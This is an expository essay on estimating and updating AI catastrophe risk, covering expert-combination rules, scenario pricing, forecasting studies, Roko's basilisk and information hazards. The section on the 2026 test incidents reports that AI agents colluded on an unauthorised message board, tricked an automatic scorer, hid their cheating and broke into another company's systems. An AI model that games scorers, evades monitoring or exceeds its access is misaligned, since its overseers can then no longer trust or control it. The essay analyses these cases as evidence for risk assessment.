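For the die, the three parts are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The formula for probability leaves out ignorance, which amounts to assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones.

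Two experts can therefore give the same probability for very different reasons. One whose opinion is [0.25, 0.75, 0] gives a probability of 25%, believes there is nothing more to learn, and puts plausibility at 25% too. Another whose opinion is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives the same probability, but has almost no evidence either way and puts plausibility at 99.7%. Experts can also disagree greatly about the probability while seeing equal evidence for catastrophe. Lohn considers a group of sceptics at 0.1% and a group of worried experts at 25%. If their opinions were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they would disagree only about how much evidence there is *against* catastrophe. Nobody asked these groups the extra question, so it is unknown whether they thought this way.

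Combining experts is harder. Suppose one is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and each has separate evidence. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, neither expert has any evidence of safety. The only way to have no evidence of catastrophe is for both experts to lack it, so the combined belief is

1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32,

and the plausibility is 1.

If each expert puts the rest of their weight on safety, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. *Yager's rule* treats conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] for catastrophe, safety and ignorance. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and divides the other weights by 0.71 so that they add up to 1, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

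An analyst may also doubt the experts. If the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, the second expert's [0.20, 0.80, 0] becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.70], where the third number is the weight assigned to ignorance.

| What the rest of each opinion means | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of safety | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
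| Certainty of safety | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of safety, but experts are 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of safety, but experts are 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The same two starting figures, 15% and 20%, produce a belief from 3% to 32%. These rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI experts often read the same papers. When evidence is shared, Lohn suggests *logarithmic pooling*, which works somewhat like averaging. With the experts at 30% reliability, it gives a belief of about 5%, between the 4.5% and 6% that their figures give separately.

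Lohn admits that the rules can give paradoxical results. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that the AI system is safe and 1% certain that it will crash the financial system, while another is 99% certain that it will seize power and 1% certain of the crash. The only outcome they both allow is the crash, so Dempster's rule makes it 100% certain.

Lohn also accepts that belief and plausibility are still attempts to quantify something unknowable, and that experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

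Officials cannot decide whether to delay the AI system from these questions alone. If an expert's opinion is [0.005, 0.245, 0.75], the probability is 2%, which is above the 1% breakeven point, but belief is only 0.5% and plausibility is 75.5%. Officials would release the system if they acted on belief and delay it if they acted on plausibility. Plausibility alone is a poor guide, because someone who knows nothing about a threat, including the aliens, has to give it a plausibility of 100%. The most useful figure here may be the 75% for ignorance, since it suggests that officials could learn a great deal from a year of testing.

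### Pricing disasters that nobody has seen

All these methods require a list of possible outcomes, and for AI the list is probably incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extend it, modelled on an exercise in which the US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented attack. One scenario described a car bomb spreading radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specified the explosive, the wind and the time of day.

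Under their proposal, one team writes detailed stories about AI catastrophes. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, then estimates how often each event would happen and how much damage it would do. An agency adds the results to what it knows from real incidents, publishes an updated estimate, and commissions the next story.

An event that happens on average once in 200 years and costs $400 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion a year. If an analyst who does not use the method still thinks of a quarter of the possible scenarios, the estimate will on average leave out three-quarters of their expected cost, or $1.5 billion a year for a scenario of this size. Carpenter and colleagues add up such gaps to show that analysts who consider only past events and whatever else occurs to them will underestimate the total expected cost. Organised speculation helps most in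 the early rounds, and less if ordinary analysts improve on their own.

Separating the two groups is meant to prevent false alarms. Someone who has spent weeks inventing a disaster may come to find it likely, whereas an underwriter has no stake in the story and can give it a probability close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues call an event a "red line event" if its expected cost would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI. They show that sceptical underwriters can stop an exaggerated story from counting as one. But this result assumes that underwriters judge probability more accurately as the imagined disaster gets worse. If they are too frightened themselves, the process can produce a false alarm that someone who had never read the story would avoid. Underwriters might also find a story more likely because it is detailed, as the forecasters did with the invasion of Poland.

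Suppose releasing an AI system now, rather than a year later, would bring 10 units of benefit from the extra year of use. Underwriters consider 15 separate stories of how the release could cause a catastrophe and give each a 1 in 1,000 chance, which adds 1 unit of expected loss per story. The total expected loss is 15 units, so the government should delay the release. With only five stories, the total would be 5 units, and the government should allow the release. Adding stories can only raise the expected loss, because none of them counts AI's benefits. A fair decision would also need stories about the benefits a delay would prevent, with estimates of their probability and value. The stories must also not overlap, or the same catastrophe will be counted twice.

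*Dark Speculation* is a theoretical paper and does not test the process. Some problems would remain even if the process worked as intended. Nobody can price a disaster that nobody has imagined, and the underwriters' estimates can't be checked without real disasters. The basic model treats catastrophes as unrelated, although one failure may trigger others. An AI system trying to cause harm might learn which scenarios people had prepared for and choose a different one. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though this would make it harder to share what people have learned.

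### Preparing for many futures

A government can also build *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, without knowing what will cause the harm. Hospitals that can work without a computer network, for example, are useful after a cyberattack by criminals, an attack by an AI system or an ordinary power cut. Such measures can be worthwhile even if people disagree about how likely each event is.

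In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and "must become central". They see *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as only one defence among many. One reason is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society cannot rely on every model being safe. They accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

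In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that AI's effects will arrive gradually. They observed that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One reason for caution is that a sepsis-detection tool that seemed accurate in its developer's tests missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, summarises them as also arguing that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The blogger thinks they may be right about the job market in 2035, but that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. In the later essay, Kapoor and colleagues also call AI "transformative", and say that human and organisational change will limit how fast its effects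 arrive.

The main objection to resilience is that it does not help if the first serious failure is final, as the faulty update was for Viking 1. It could still help if a catastrophe grew out of smaller failures. Carlsmith originally estimated that AI systems that had already caused a trillion dollars of damage would have a 40% chance of going on to disempower nearly everyone. If stronger defences cut that to 20%, the overall risk would fall from about 5% to about 2.6%. Those defences would help much less if the AI systems stayed hidden until they were strong enough to succeed on their first attempt.

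Resilience is a reason to strengthen defences whether or not the government delays the AI system. By itself it does not favour delaying or not delaying, but it makes a delay more valuable if people use the year to strengthen defences.

### The rules applied to a year's delay

The table uses the original values of 10 for an extra year of benefits and −1,000 for a catastrophe.

| Rule | What it needs to know | Advice on the delay | How it fails |
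|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | A list of outcomes and their values | Delay | Splitting one outcome into two changes the probabilities |
| Breakeven analysis | Values and a range of probabilities | Delay if the whole range is above about 1% | No answer if the range includes the breakeven point |
| Burden of proof on the developer | What counts as adequate proof of safety | Delay until the company provides it | A strict standard becomes a ban, and a lax one achieves little |
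| Maximin | A ranking of outcomes | Delay, unless delay has an equally bad worst case | Ignores how much people give up |
| Maximin under Gardiner's conditions | Also whether the threat is realistic and the lost benefits matter little | Delay if both are true | Judging what is realistic requires a rough probability |
| Minimax regret | A list of outcomes and their values | Delay, but release if delay might let a careless rival cause a catastrophe | One added possibility can reverse the answer |
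| Belief and plausibility | The strength of evidence for and against catastrophe | None without a further rule | Different ways of combining experts give very different results |
| Scenario writers and underwriters | Separate scenarios, with a probability and a loss for each | Delay if the expected losses exceed 10 | Misses unimagined disasters, and nobody can check the estimates |
| Resilience | Which kinds of damage society could withstand | Strengthen defences either way | Does not help if the first failure is final |

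## Revising the estimate when part of the scenario happens

Parts of the scenario may come true after people have settled on an estimate or policy. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at several companies entered outside computer systems while their developers were testing them. People who had put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, and others who had put it at 25%, then had to decide whether to change their estimates.

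### How far evidence should move an estimate

The answer depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Probability theory gives a simple rule for using it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. The forecaster thinks AI agents have a 60% chance of breaking out of a test within a year if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio for a breakout is 60% ÷ 20%, or 3, so a breakout would change the odds to 3 to 9 and raise the estimate to 25%. If the year passes without a breakout, the ratio is 40% ÷ 80%, or 0.5, so the odds become 1 to 18 and the estimate falls to 5.3%.

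Before the year starts, the forecaster's overall chance of a breakout is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 24%. Weighting the two possible new estimates by their chances gives

0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3% ≈ 10%,

which is the original estimate. The two possibilities must always balance like this, so anyone who is sure of being more worried next year should be more worried already.

If a breakout is equally likely whether or not AI is heading for catastrophe, the likelihood ratio is 1 and nobody should change their estimate. An event that had a 2% chance either way would surprise everybody, but it would not be evidence about the catastrophe.

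The same evidence also leaves people with very different estimates if they started far apart. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises a worried person's estimate from 25% to 77%, but a sceptic's only from 0.1% to 1%. A sceptic who ends up at 1% may therefore have given the evidence its full weight.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, after its 2022 tournament had failed to bring the two sides together, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

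The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the worried experts. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried expert for 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates.

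They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. This is narrower than Carlsmith's definition because it leaves out a future in which AI takes power but many people live on in a rich economy.

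| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model.

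Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the two sides failed to agree, since in a survey at the end each could list the other's main arguments much as the other side would have put them. Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had mixed results too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

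### What would change their minds

The organisers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. They measured the value of each crux by how much its answer would change someone's estimate, weighted by the chance of each possible answer. So an event that would greatly change the estimate has little value as a crux if it almost certainly won't happen.

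Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a good crux for a worried expert who starts at 25%. The event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. These figures balance, since

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The event has about a 5% chance of happening in futures that end in catastrophe (0.2 × 0.062 ÷ 0.25) and a 25% chance in the others (0.2 × 0.938 ÷ 0.75), so it is five times as likely in futures without a catastrophe (a likelihood ratio of 5). For at least half of the worried experts, at least one question in the study was roughly this informative or more so. By the study's measure, learning the answer to such a question is worth about 5% as much as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

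The question that most reduced the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR, or a similar organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried expert 25%.

One typical pair started at 0.2% and 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. A positive finding would move them to 0.22% and 30.5%, widening the gap. Without one, they would be at about 0.2% and 19.4%. Both thought this second result more likely, and on average learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap. The convergence comes mostly from worried people lowering their estimates if years pass without the dangerous abilities appearing.

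Sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their estimates more than theory would. If METR reported these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events, it would rise to 1.3%. The worried experts gave more weight to alignment research. Their median would fall to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution in principle, whereas the median sceptic's estimate would not change.

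Each side also trusted its own experts. The worried experts' median estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change. For sceptics, the most important question was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

Some popular topics were poor cruxes. Faster American economic growth would not change either side's median estimate, and neither would four published examples of AI models independently adopting subgoals such as acquiring resources. One worried expert said such examples are "not very difficult to demonstrate". Evidence that researchers could easily produce whether or not AI is dangerous has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

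### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The two sides were much closer about the distant future. Sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and worried experts 40%, that AI would lead to at least one of several bad outcomes within a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Both sides also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (sceptics gave this a 90% chance and worried experts 88%).

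Worried and sceptical experts disagreed about when the harm would come. The worried experts gave the bad outcomes a 35% chance before 2100 and only 4% in the nine centuries after that. The sceptics gave them 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% after that. The median worried expert expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. A sceptic would learn very little if 2030 passed without trouble, because sceptics did not expect trouble so soon.

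Much of the remaining disagreement was about what counts as good evidence. Sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps. They thought that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, and that the world usually changes slowly. Worried experts were more willing to rely on such arguments, and thought that many things would have to go right for people to survive alongside something more intelligent. New facts about AI can't easily settle this dispute. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, divides disagreements into those about definitions, facts, causes and morals. An event is most directly relevant to the disagreements about facts.

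People's predictions of how they would change their minds may also be wrong. Worried experts had mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several then lowered them because of political attention to AI. Assuming that AI had killed people in two escalating events, the worried experts' median estimate was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, and 17% when they spent about an hour on a version of the same question. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%, perhaps because some experts imagined that AI was out of control and others that the events had frightened people into acting.

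### The test incidents of 2026

In the best-documented incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

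According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They also tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The incident bears on some of Carlsmith's six steps much more than on others.

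| Step | What the incident adds |
|---|---|
| 1. Building capable systems becomes possible | Agents planned and cooperated for days without human direction |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | Almost nothing |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | A leading developer's agents pursued goals it did not intend, but a fix might be easy |
| 4. Systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | Agents sought unauthorised access, but the damage was nowhere near this scale |
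| 5. Nearly everyone permanently loses power | Little, because people discovered the attack and contained it |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | Nothing |

The incident is also evidence about safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation, who told Reuters that OpenAI had not noticed the attack during the days it lasted. The METR investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked in general. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists other questions that METR wanted investigators to answer after such incidents, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether a particular part of their training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned changes would remove that cause. The answers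 would be much more informative about the third and fourth steps than the break-in alone.

### One event, several readings

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, listed five things she had got wrong before the investigation. For instance, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted to steal the answers. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thought that agents would probably be able to establish a hidden foothold inside an AI company within another six months, and that the next group might hide its activity better. But she gave no probability of a takeover from before or after the investigation, so readers can't tell how much her estimate changed.

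Other people drew less alarming conclusions. A commenter on Cotra's essay suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task, and hid information because it helped them do so. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that some experts accused OpenAI of wrongly blaming the technology. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* focuses more on the operators' failure to monitor their agents and prepare for unauthorised activity. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also distinguishes what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed.

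Safeguards also fail in the catastrophe scenario, so bad monitoring during the incident doesn't count against it. Bad monitoring can still make the incident weaker evidence about the agents. If any capable agent would break out of such a poorly guarded test, a breakout is about as likely whether or not future systems will be dangerous. But the agents' cooperation and their attempts to hide their cheating may be harder to explain by bad monitoring alone.

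The 2023 study lets readers compare these reactions with what sceptics had said in advance. The incident alone does not answer the METR question. Breaking into another company's systems is one way to acquire resources, but Greenblatt does not report in the summary that agents copied themselves or avoided deactivation outside the laboratory.

Another of the study's questions, closer to the incident, was whether a developer would try to disable an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after the system showed power-seeking behaviour. Autonomous hacking counted as such behaviour. A positive answer would put the median sceptic's estimate at 0.20% instead of 0.12%, and the median worried expert's at 30% instead of about 18%. The incident involved hacking, but a positive answer also requires an attempt to disable the system because of it. Even then, a sceptic who moved only to 0.20% would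 be revising their estimate as they had said they would.

An alarming event can also lower an estimate if it leads people to protect themselves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, some forecasters expected warning events to prompt protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Public alarm and legal action followed the incidents. Someone could therefore decide that AI agents are more dangerous than they had thought, but that a catastrophe is no more likely.

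### Counting everything as confirmation

Some people find support for their view in whatever happens. A worried person may treat a breakout as proof of danger and a year without one as proof that AI systems are hiding their abilities. But if their estimate of the risk starts at 10%, it can't rise to 15% after a breakout and also to 12% without one, because the two results must average 10% when weighted by how likely each outcome is. A sceptic makes the same mistake by treating a quiet year as proof that AI is harmless and a contained breakout as proof that safeguards work.

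This mistake is easier to make when an event has two plausible meanings. Some worried experts in the 2023 study said that a positive METR finding would raise their estimates because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Others said it would lower them because it would show that the tests worked. Either answer is reasonable if given beforehand, but someone who chooses between them afterwards can always pick the one that suits them.

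Counting similar events as separate evidence also exaggerates their effect. Suppose a breakout at one company has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises a 10% estimate to 14%. Breakouts at four companies would raise it to 36% if each had the same ratio even after the earlier ones were known. But the companies may use similar training methods and tests. If the first breakout made the other three almost certain whichever view is correct, the estimate should stay near 14%. Tests without breakouts are also evidence, although they rarely make the news.

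### Moving the standard of proof

Another failure is to ask for particular evidence and then reject it when it arrives. A sceptic might say that only real misbehaviour outside a laboratory would convince them, and then dismiss the first case because the developer had weakened the safeguards for a test. A worried person might predict that AI will copy itself and avoid deactivation by 2030, and then say in 2031, when this has not happened, that the date never mattered.

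An objection is more credible if someone raises it before the event. In 2023, one sceptic in the study explained why even a positive METR finding might not mean disaster. The models might only barely have the abilities, they might never use them outside a test or harm anyone with them, and the finding would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards. If this sceptic's estimate barely changes after such a finding, nobody can fairly accuse them of inventing an excuse afterwards.

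Companies can also be vague about their own standards, which are of limited use if nobody has to say whether a system has met them. After the Hugging Face incident, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* asked whether the model involved met the "Critical" standard that OpenAI had set in advance. OpenAI did not answer that day, though it had told *Fortune* it was conducting a "thorough review".

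People sometimes discover that a standard was badly chosen only when something meets it. They can then explain what was wrong with it, revise their estimate by whatever smaller amount the evidence still supports, and name a better standard before the next event.

### Writing it down beforehand

The best protection against both failures is to write down in advance which events would raise the estimate and which would lower it. Each entry needs a deadline, a chance of happening, and the estimates that would follow if it did or didn't happen. Here are two possible entries for someone who now puts the risk at 10%:

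| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside investigators find that AI agents hid from their developer for a month | 20% | 18% | 8% |
| Developers trace such behaviour to its cause in training, and outside tests show that removing the cause stops it | 40% | 7% | 12% |

In each row, the two possible estimates average 10% when weighted by their chances. If they didn't, either the chance or one of the estimates would have to change. The entries should also specify who will decide whether the event has happened. The METR question relied on a named organisation's conclusion, whereas "a real demonstration of danger" lets everyone judge for themselves.

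Readers can't simply add the effects of several entries, because one event may make another more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask participants how they would react if several surprising events happened at once, so their study does not show how much a combination would move either side.

Ten minutes is probably too little time for this exercise, given how much the worried experts' answers changed when they spent an hour. It also helps to repeat the original question on a fixed date, so that people don't reconsider only when there is dramatic news. The Forecasting Research Institute does something similar with its standing panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeats a question that the institute first asked in the summer of 2025.

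Some important events will not be on any list made in advance. When one happens, before reading how their own side interprets it, people can still write down how likely the event would have seemed a month earlier if AI was heading for catastrophe, and how likely if it wasn't.

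## Deciding what to say in public

Someone who has estimated a risk must still decide whether to share the estimate. A warning may frighten people about a danger that does not exist, but they may be unprepared for a real one if nobody warns them. Trying to suppress discussion of a scenario can also draw attention to it, as happened in the best-known case involving AI, which began in 2010.

### Roko's basilisk

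In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on Less Wrong, a blog about reasoning that Yudkowsky had founded. People later called the argument *Roko's basilisk*, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just learning of it was supposed to put readers in danger.

The argument relies on an unusual idea about decisions. Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or to betray the other. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Under *causal decision theory*, the most popular theory among academic decision theorists, a player judges a choice only by what it causes. Betrayal then pays more whatever the other player does, since $15 beats $10 and $1 beats nothing. But if the other player is an exact copy who will make the same choice, the only possible results are $10 each or $1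 each. Yudkowsky proposed a *timeless decision theory*, under which the copies cooperate because each treats the two choices as linked, although neither causes the other. In principle, such a link could also exist between people now and a future AI, if the people could predict how the AI would reason.

Roko used this idea in roughly five steps:

1. People will one day build a very powerful AI that wants what is best for humanity.
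2. It could do more good if it existed sooner, so it would want people in its past to have done more to create it.
3. Some people know how much is at stake but give only part of their spare income to the cause.
4. They would give more if they expected the AI to torture them for holding back.
5. The AI therefore has a reason to punish them, especially those who had thought about this argument, since they could have foreseen the punishment.

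Roko meant the argument as an objection to Yudkowsky's ideas about how a good AI should work, not as a way to raise money. He concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons this way.

The threat applies to a particular reader only if several conditions hold. Somebody must build the AI, and its goals must allow torture. It must use a decision theory in which punishing people later can count as influencing what they did earlier. It must be able to find the reader, or recreate them if they have died. The reader must be able to predict the AI's reasoning in detail and must tend to give in to threats.

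Under causal decision theory, the AI has no reason to carry out the threat. By the time it exists, the reader has either helped or not, and torture cannot change that. Other Less Wrong users generally rejected Roko's argument.

Decision theories that link one agent's choice to another's do not easily make the threat credible. In the game with a copy, each player knows exactly how the other reasons, but nobody in 2010 knew the inner workings of an AI that had yet to be designed. Yudkowsky later wrote that no one on Earth, himself included, knew enough to make themselves vulnerable to this blackmail, even on purpose. An AI would also do best if people believed its threat but it never spent resources carrying it out, so the threat would probably be a bluff.

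People can also remove the motive for a threat by refusing to reward it. In another context, Yudkowsky discussed a game in which two players get nothing unless they agree on how to divide $10. If one demands $6 and the other thinks $5 is fair, the second can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, and so gains nothing by demanding more than a fair share. Nobody has formally proved how best to respond to blackmail in general, but blackmailers have little reason to target someone known never to give in.

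Finally, a different AI might punish people who had obeyed the first one. Nobody has better evidence for one threat than for the other, so neither is a reason to act. People make the same reply to Pascal's mugging, but the reply is stronger here because Pascal's mugger makes his demand in person.

### What the ban achieved

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic. At the time, he said that the post might give people nightmares, and that thinking about such an AI in enough detail might give it a motive to carry out its threats, though he doubted that anyone knew enough for that. He later said that he had never believed Roko's version, but had feared that somebody might find a version that worked. He thought the probability of this was irrelevant, because readers would gain nothing from such an idea. He also admitted that yelling at Roko had been foolish, and that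 he should have made clear that he didn't think the argument was right.

Even a tiny risk is a reason not to spread an idea that benefits nobody, but only if suppressing it does no harm. Within months of Less Wrong's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk, an anonymous editor of the website RationalWiki took the ban as proof that Less Wrong's users accepted the argument. The ban kept those users from explaining on their own site that they didn't. In 2014 *Slate* published an article about the basilisk called "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Some websites described it as a way to extract donations, the reverse of what Roko intended, but gave no example of anyone using it that way. Less Wrong had lifted the ban by 2015.

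This case shows that a visible ban can attract attention, but it doesn't show how often bans do so, because people rarely hear about attempts at suppression that succeed. The basilisk might also have spread without a ban, since it is strange and easy to retell.

There is little good evidence about distressed readers. Roko wrote that one person at the research institute where Yudkowsky worked had suffered "terrible nightmares" and wished to remain anonymous. Another Less Wrong user later remembered somebody, perhaps the same person, who was prone to anxiety and obsession and had been badly upset. A third user thought that only a few users took the argument very seriously. The argument probably did frighten at least one person, but these recollections cannot show how many others it upset or for how long, and the ban made that harder to find out.

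### When to withhold information

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information. The basilisk meets this definition only if some version of it works, although false ideas can also upset people.

Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can be dangerous. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that a skilled person could develop without further help. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out something already public, because attackers then know where to look. An *evocation hazard* comes from the presentation, as when a vivid description disturbs people who could have read a dry one calmly.

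These distinctions help separate a warning about AI from the details that would make the warning dangerous. A researcher can warn that AI might help someone make a biological weapon without naming the virus or the method. A warning that companies may lose control of their systems gives an attacker very little help, and the people at risk need it to decide what they want their governments to do. Withholding information makes most sense when the information is specific, few people have it, it would help attackers more than defenders, and nobody will notice that it is missing. Yudkowsky's ban did not meet the last condition because Roko's post was already public.

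Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, since ignorance has dangers too. When the danger comes from knowing only part of the truth, it may help to say more. He also warns that secrecy has often served special interests. An AI company that keeps quiet about a dangerous flaw may be protecting the public, its reputation or both, and outsiders cannot tell which unless someone independent has seen the evidence.

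Embarrassment can also keep people silent. Bostrom observes that serious researchers may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, leaving an important danger unstudied. The writer Peter Hurford has argued that promoting many odd ideas at once makes people less likely to take any of them seriously. Someone who wants others to consider the possibility of losing control of AI therefore has a good reason not to mention the basilisk, even though it is harmless.

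### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years helping to train AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, replied that Coxon was right and put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes both men's posts at length.

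Others soon joined in. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" in the next few years. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed older estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

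| Speaker | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, on what AI developers believe | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | None ("could") |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Marks, on what AI developers believe | Extinction or something similarly bad | Next few years | None ("could") |
| Christiano | Apparently, permanent loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
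| Hinton | Extinction | None reported | 10% to 20% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | 25% |

Nobody can rank these people by how worried they are, because they were describing different events. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of extinction, shows how much an estimate depends on the outcome. In 2023 Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in the same period. Both figures assume that powerful AI exists, so they are not directly comparable with his 15%.

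Christiano's two deadlines say more than either would alone. He gives a 96% chance of getting through the first year without a catastrophe and an 85% chance of getting through all three. If the first year goes well, the chance of a catastrophe in the next two is

(0.96 − 0.85) ÷ 0.96 = 0.115, or 11.5%,

which is about 6% a year. He therefore expects the danger to grow after the first year.

### How the coverage changed the claims

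Coxon and Hubinger used deadlines that are easy to confuse. Coxon's was the end of the decade, little more than three years away, while Hubinger's was "the next decade", which runs until 2036. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* pointed out the difference and reported that Hubinger considered today's models low risk. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* used the wrong deadline for Coxon in its headline. The headline of Briefly News' *Shut It Down* called Hubinger a former employee and gave his 10% figure without a deadline, though the article included it.

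These slips change the size of the claim. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, while the same 10% by the end of 2029 would be about 3% a year.

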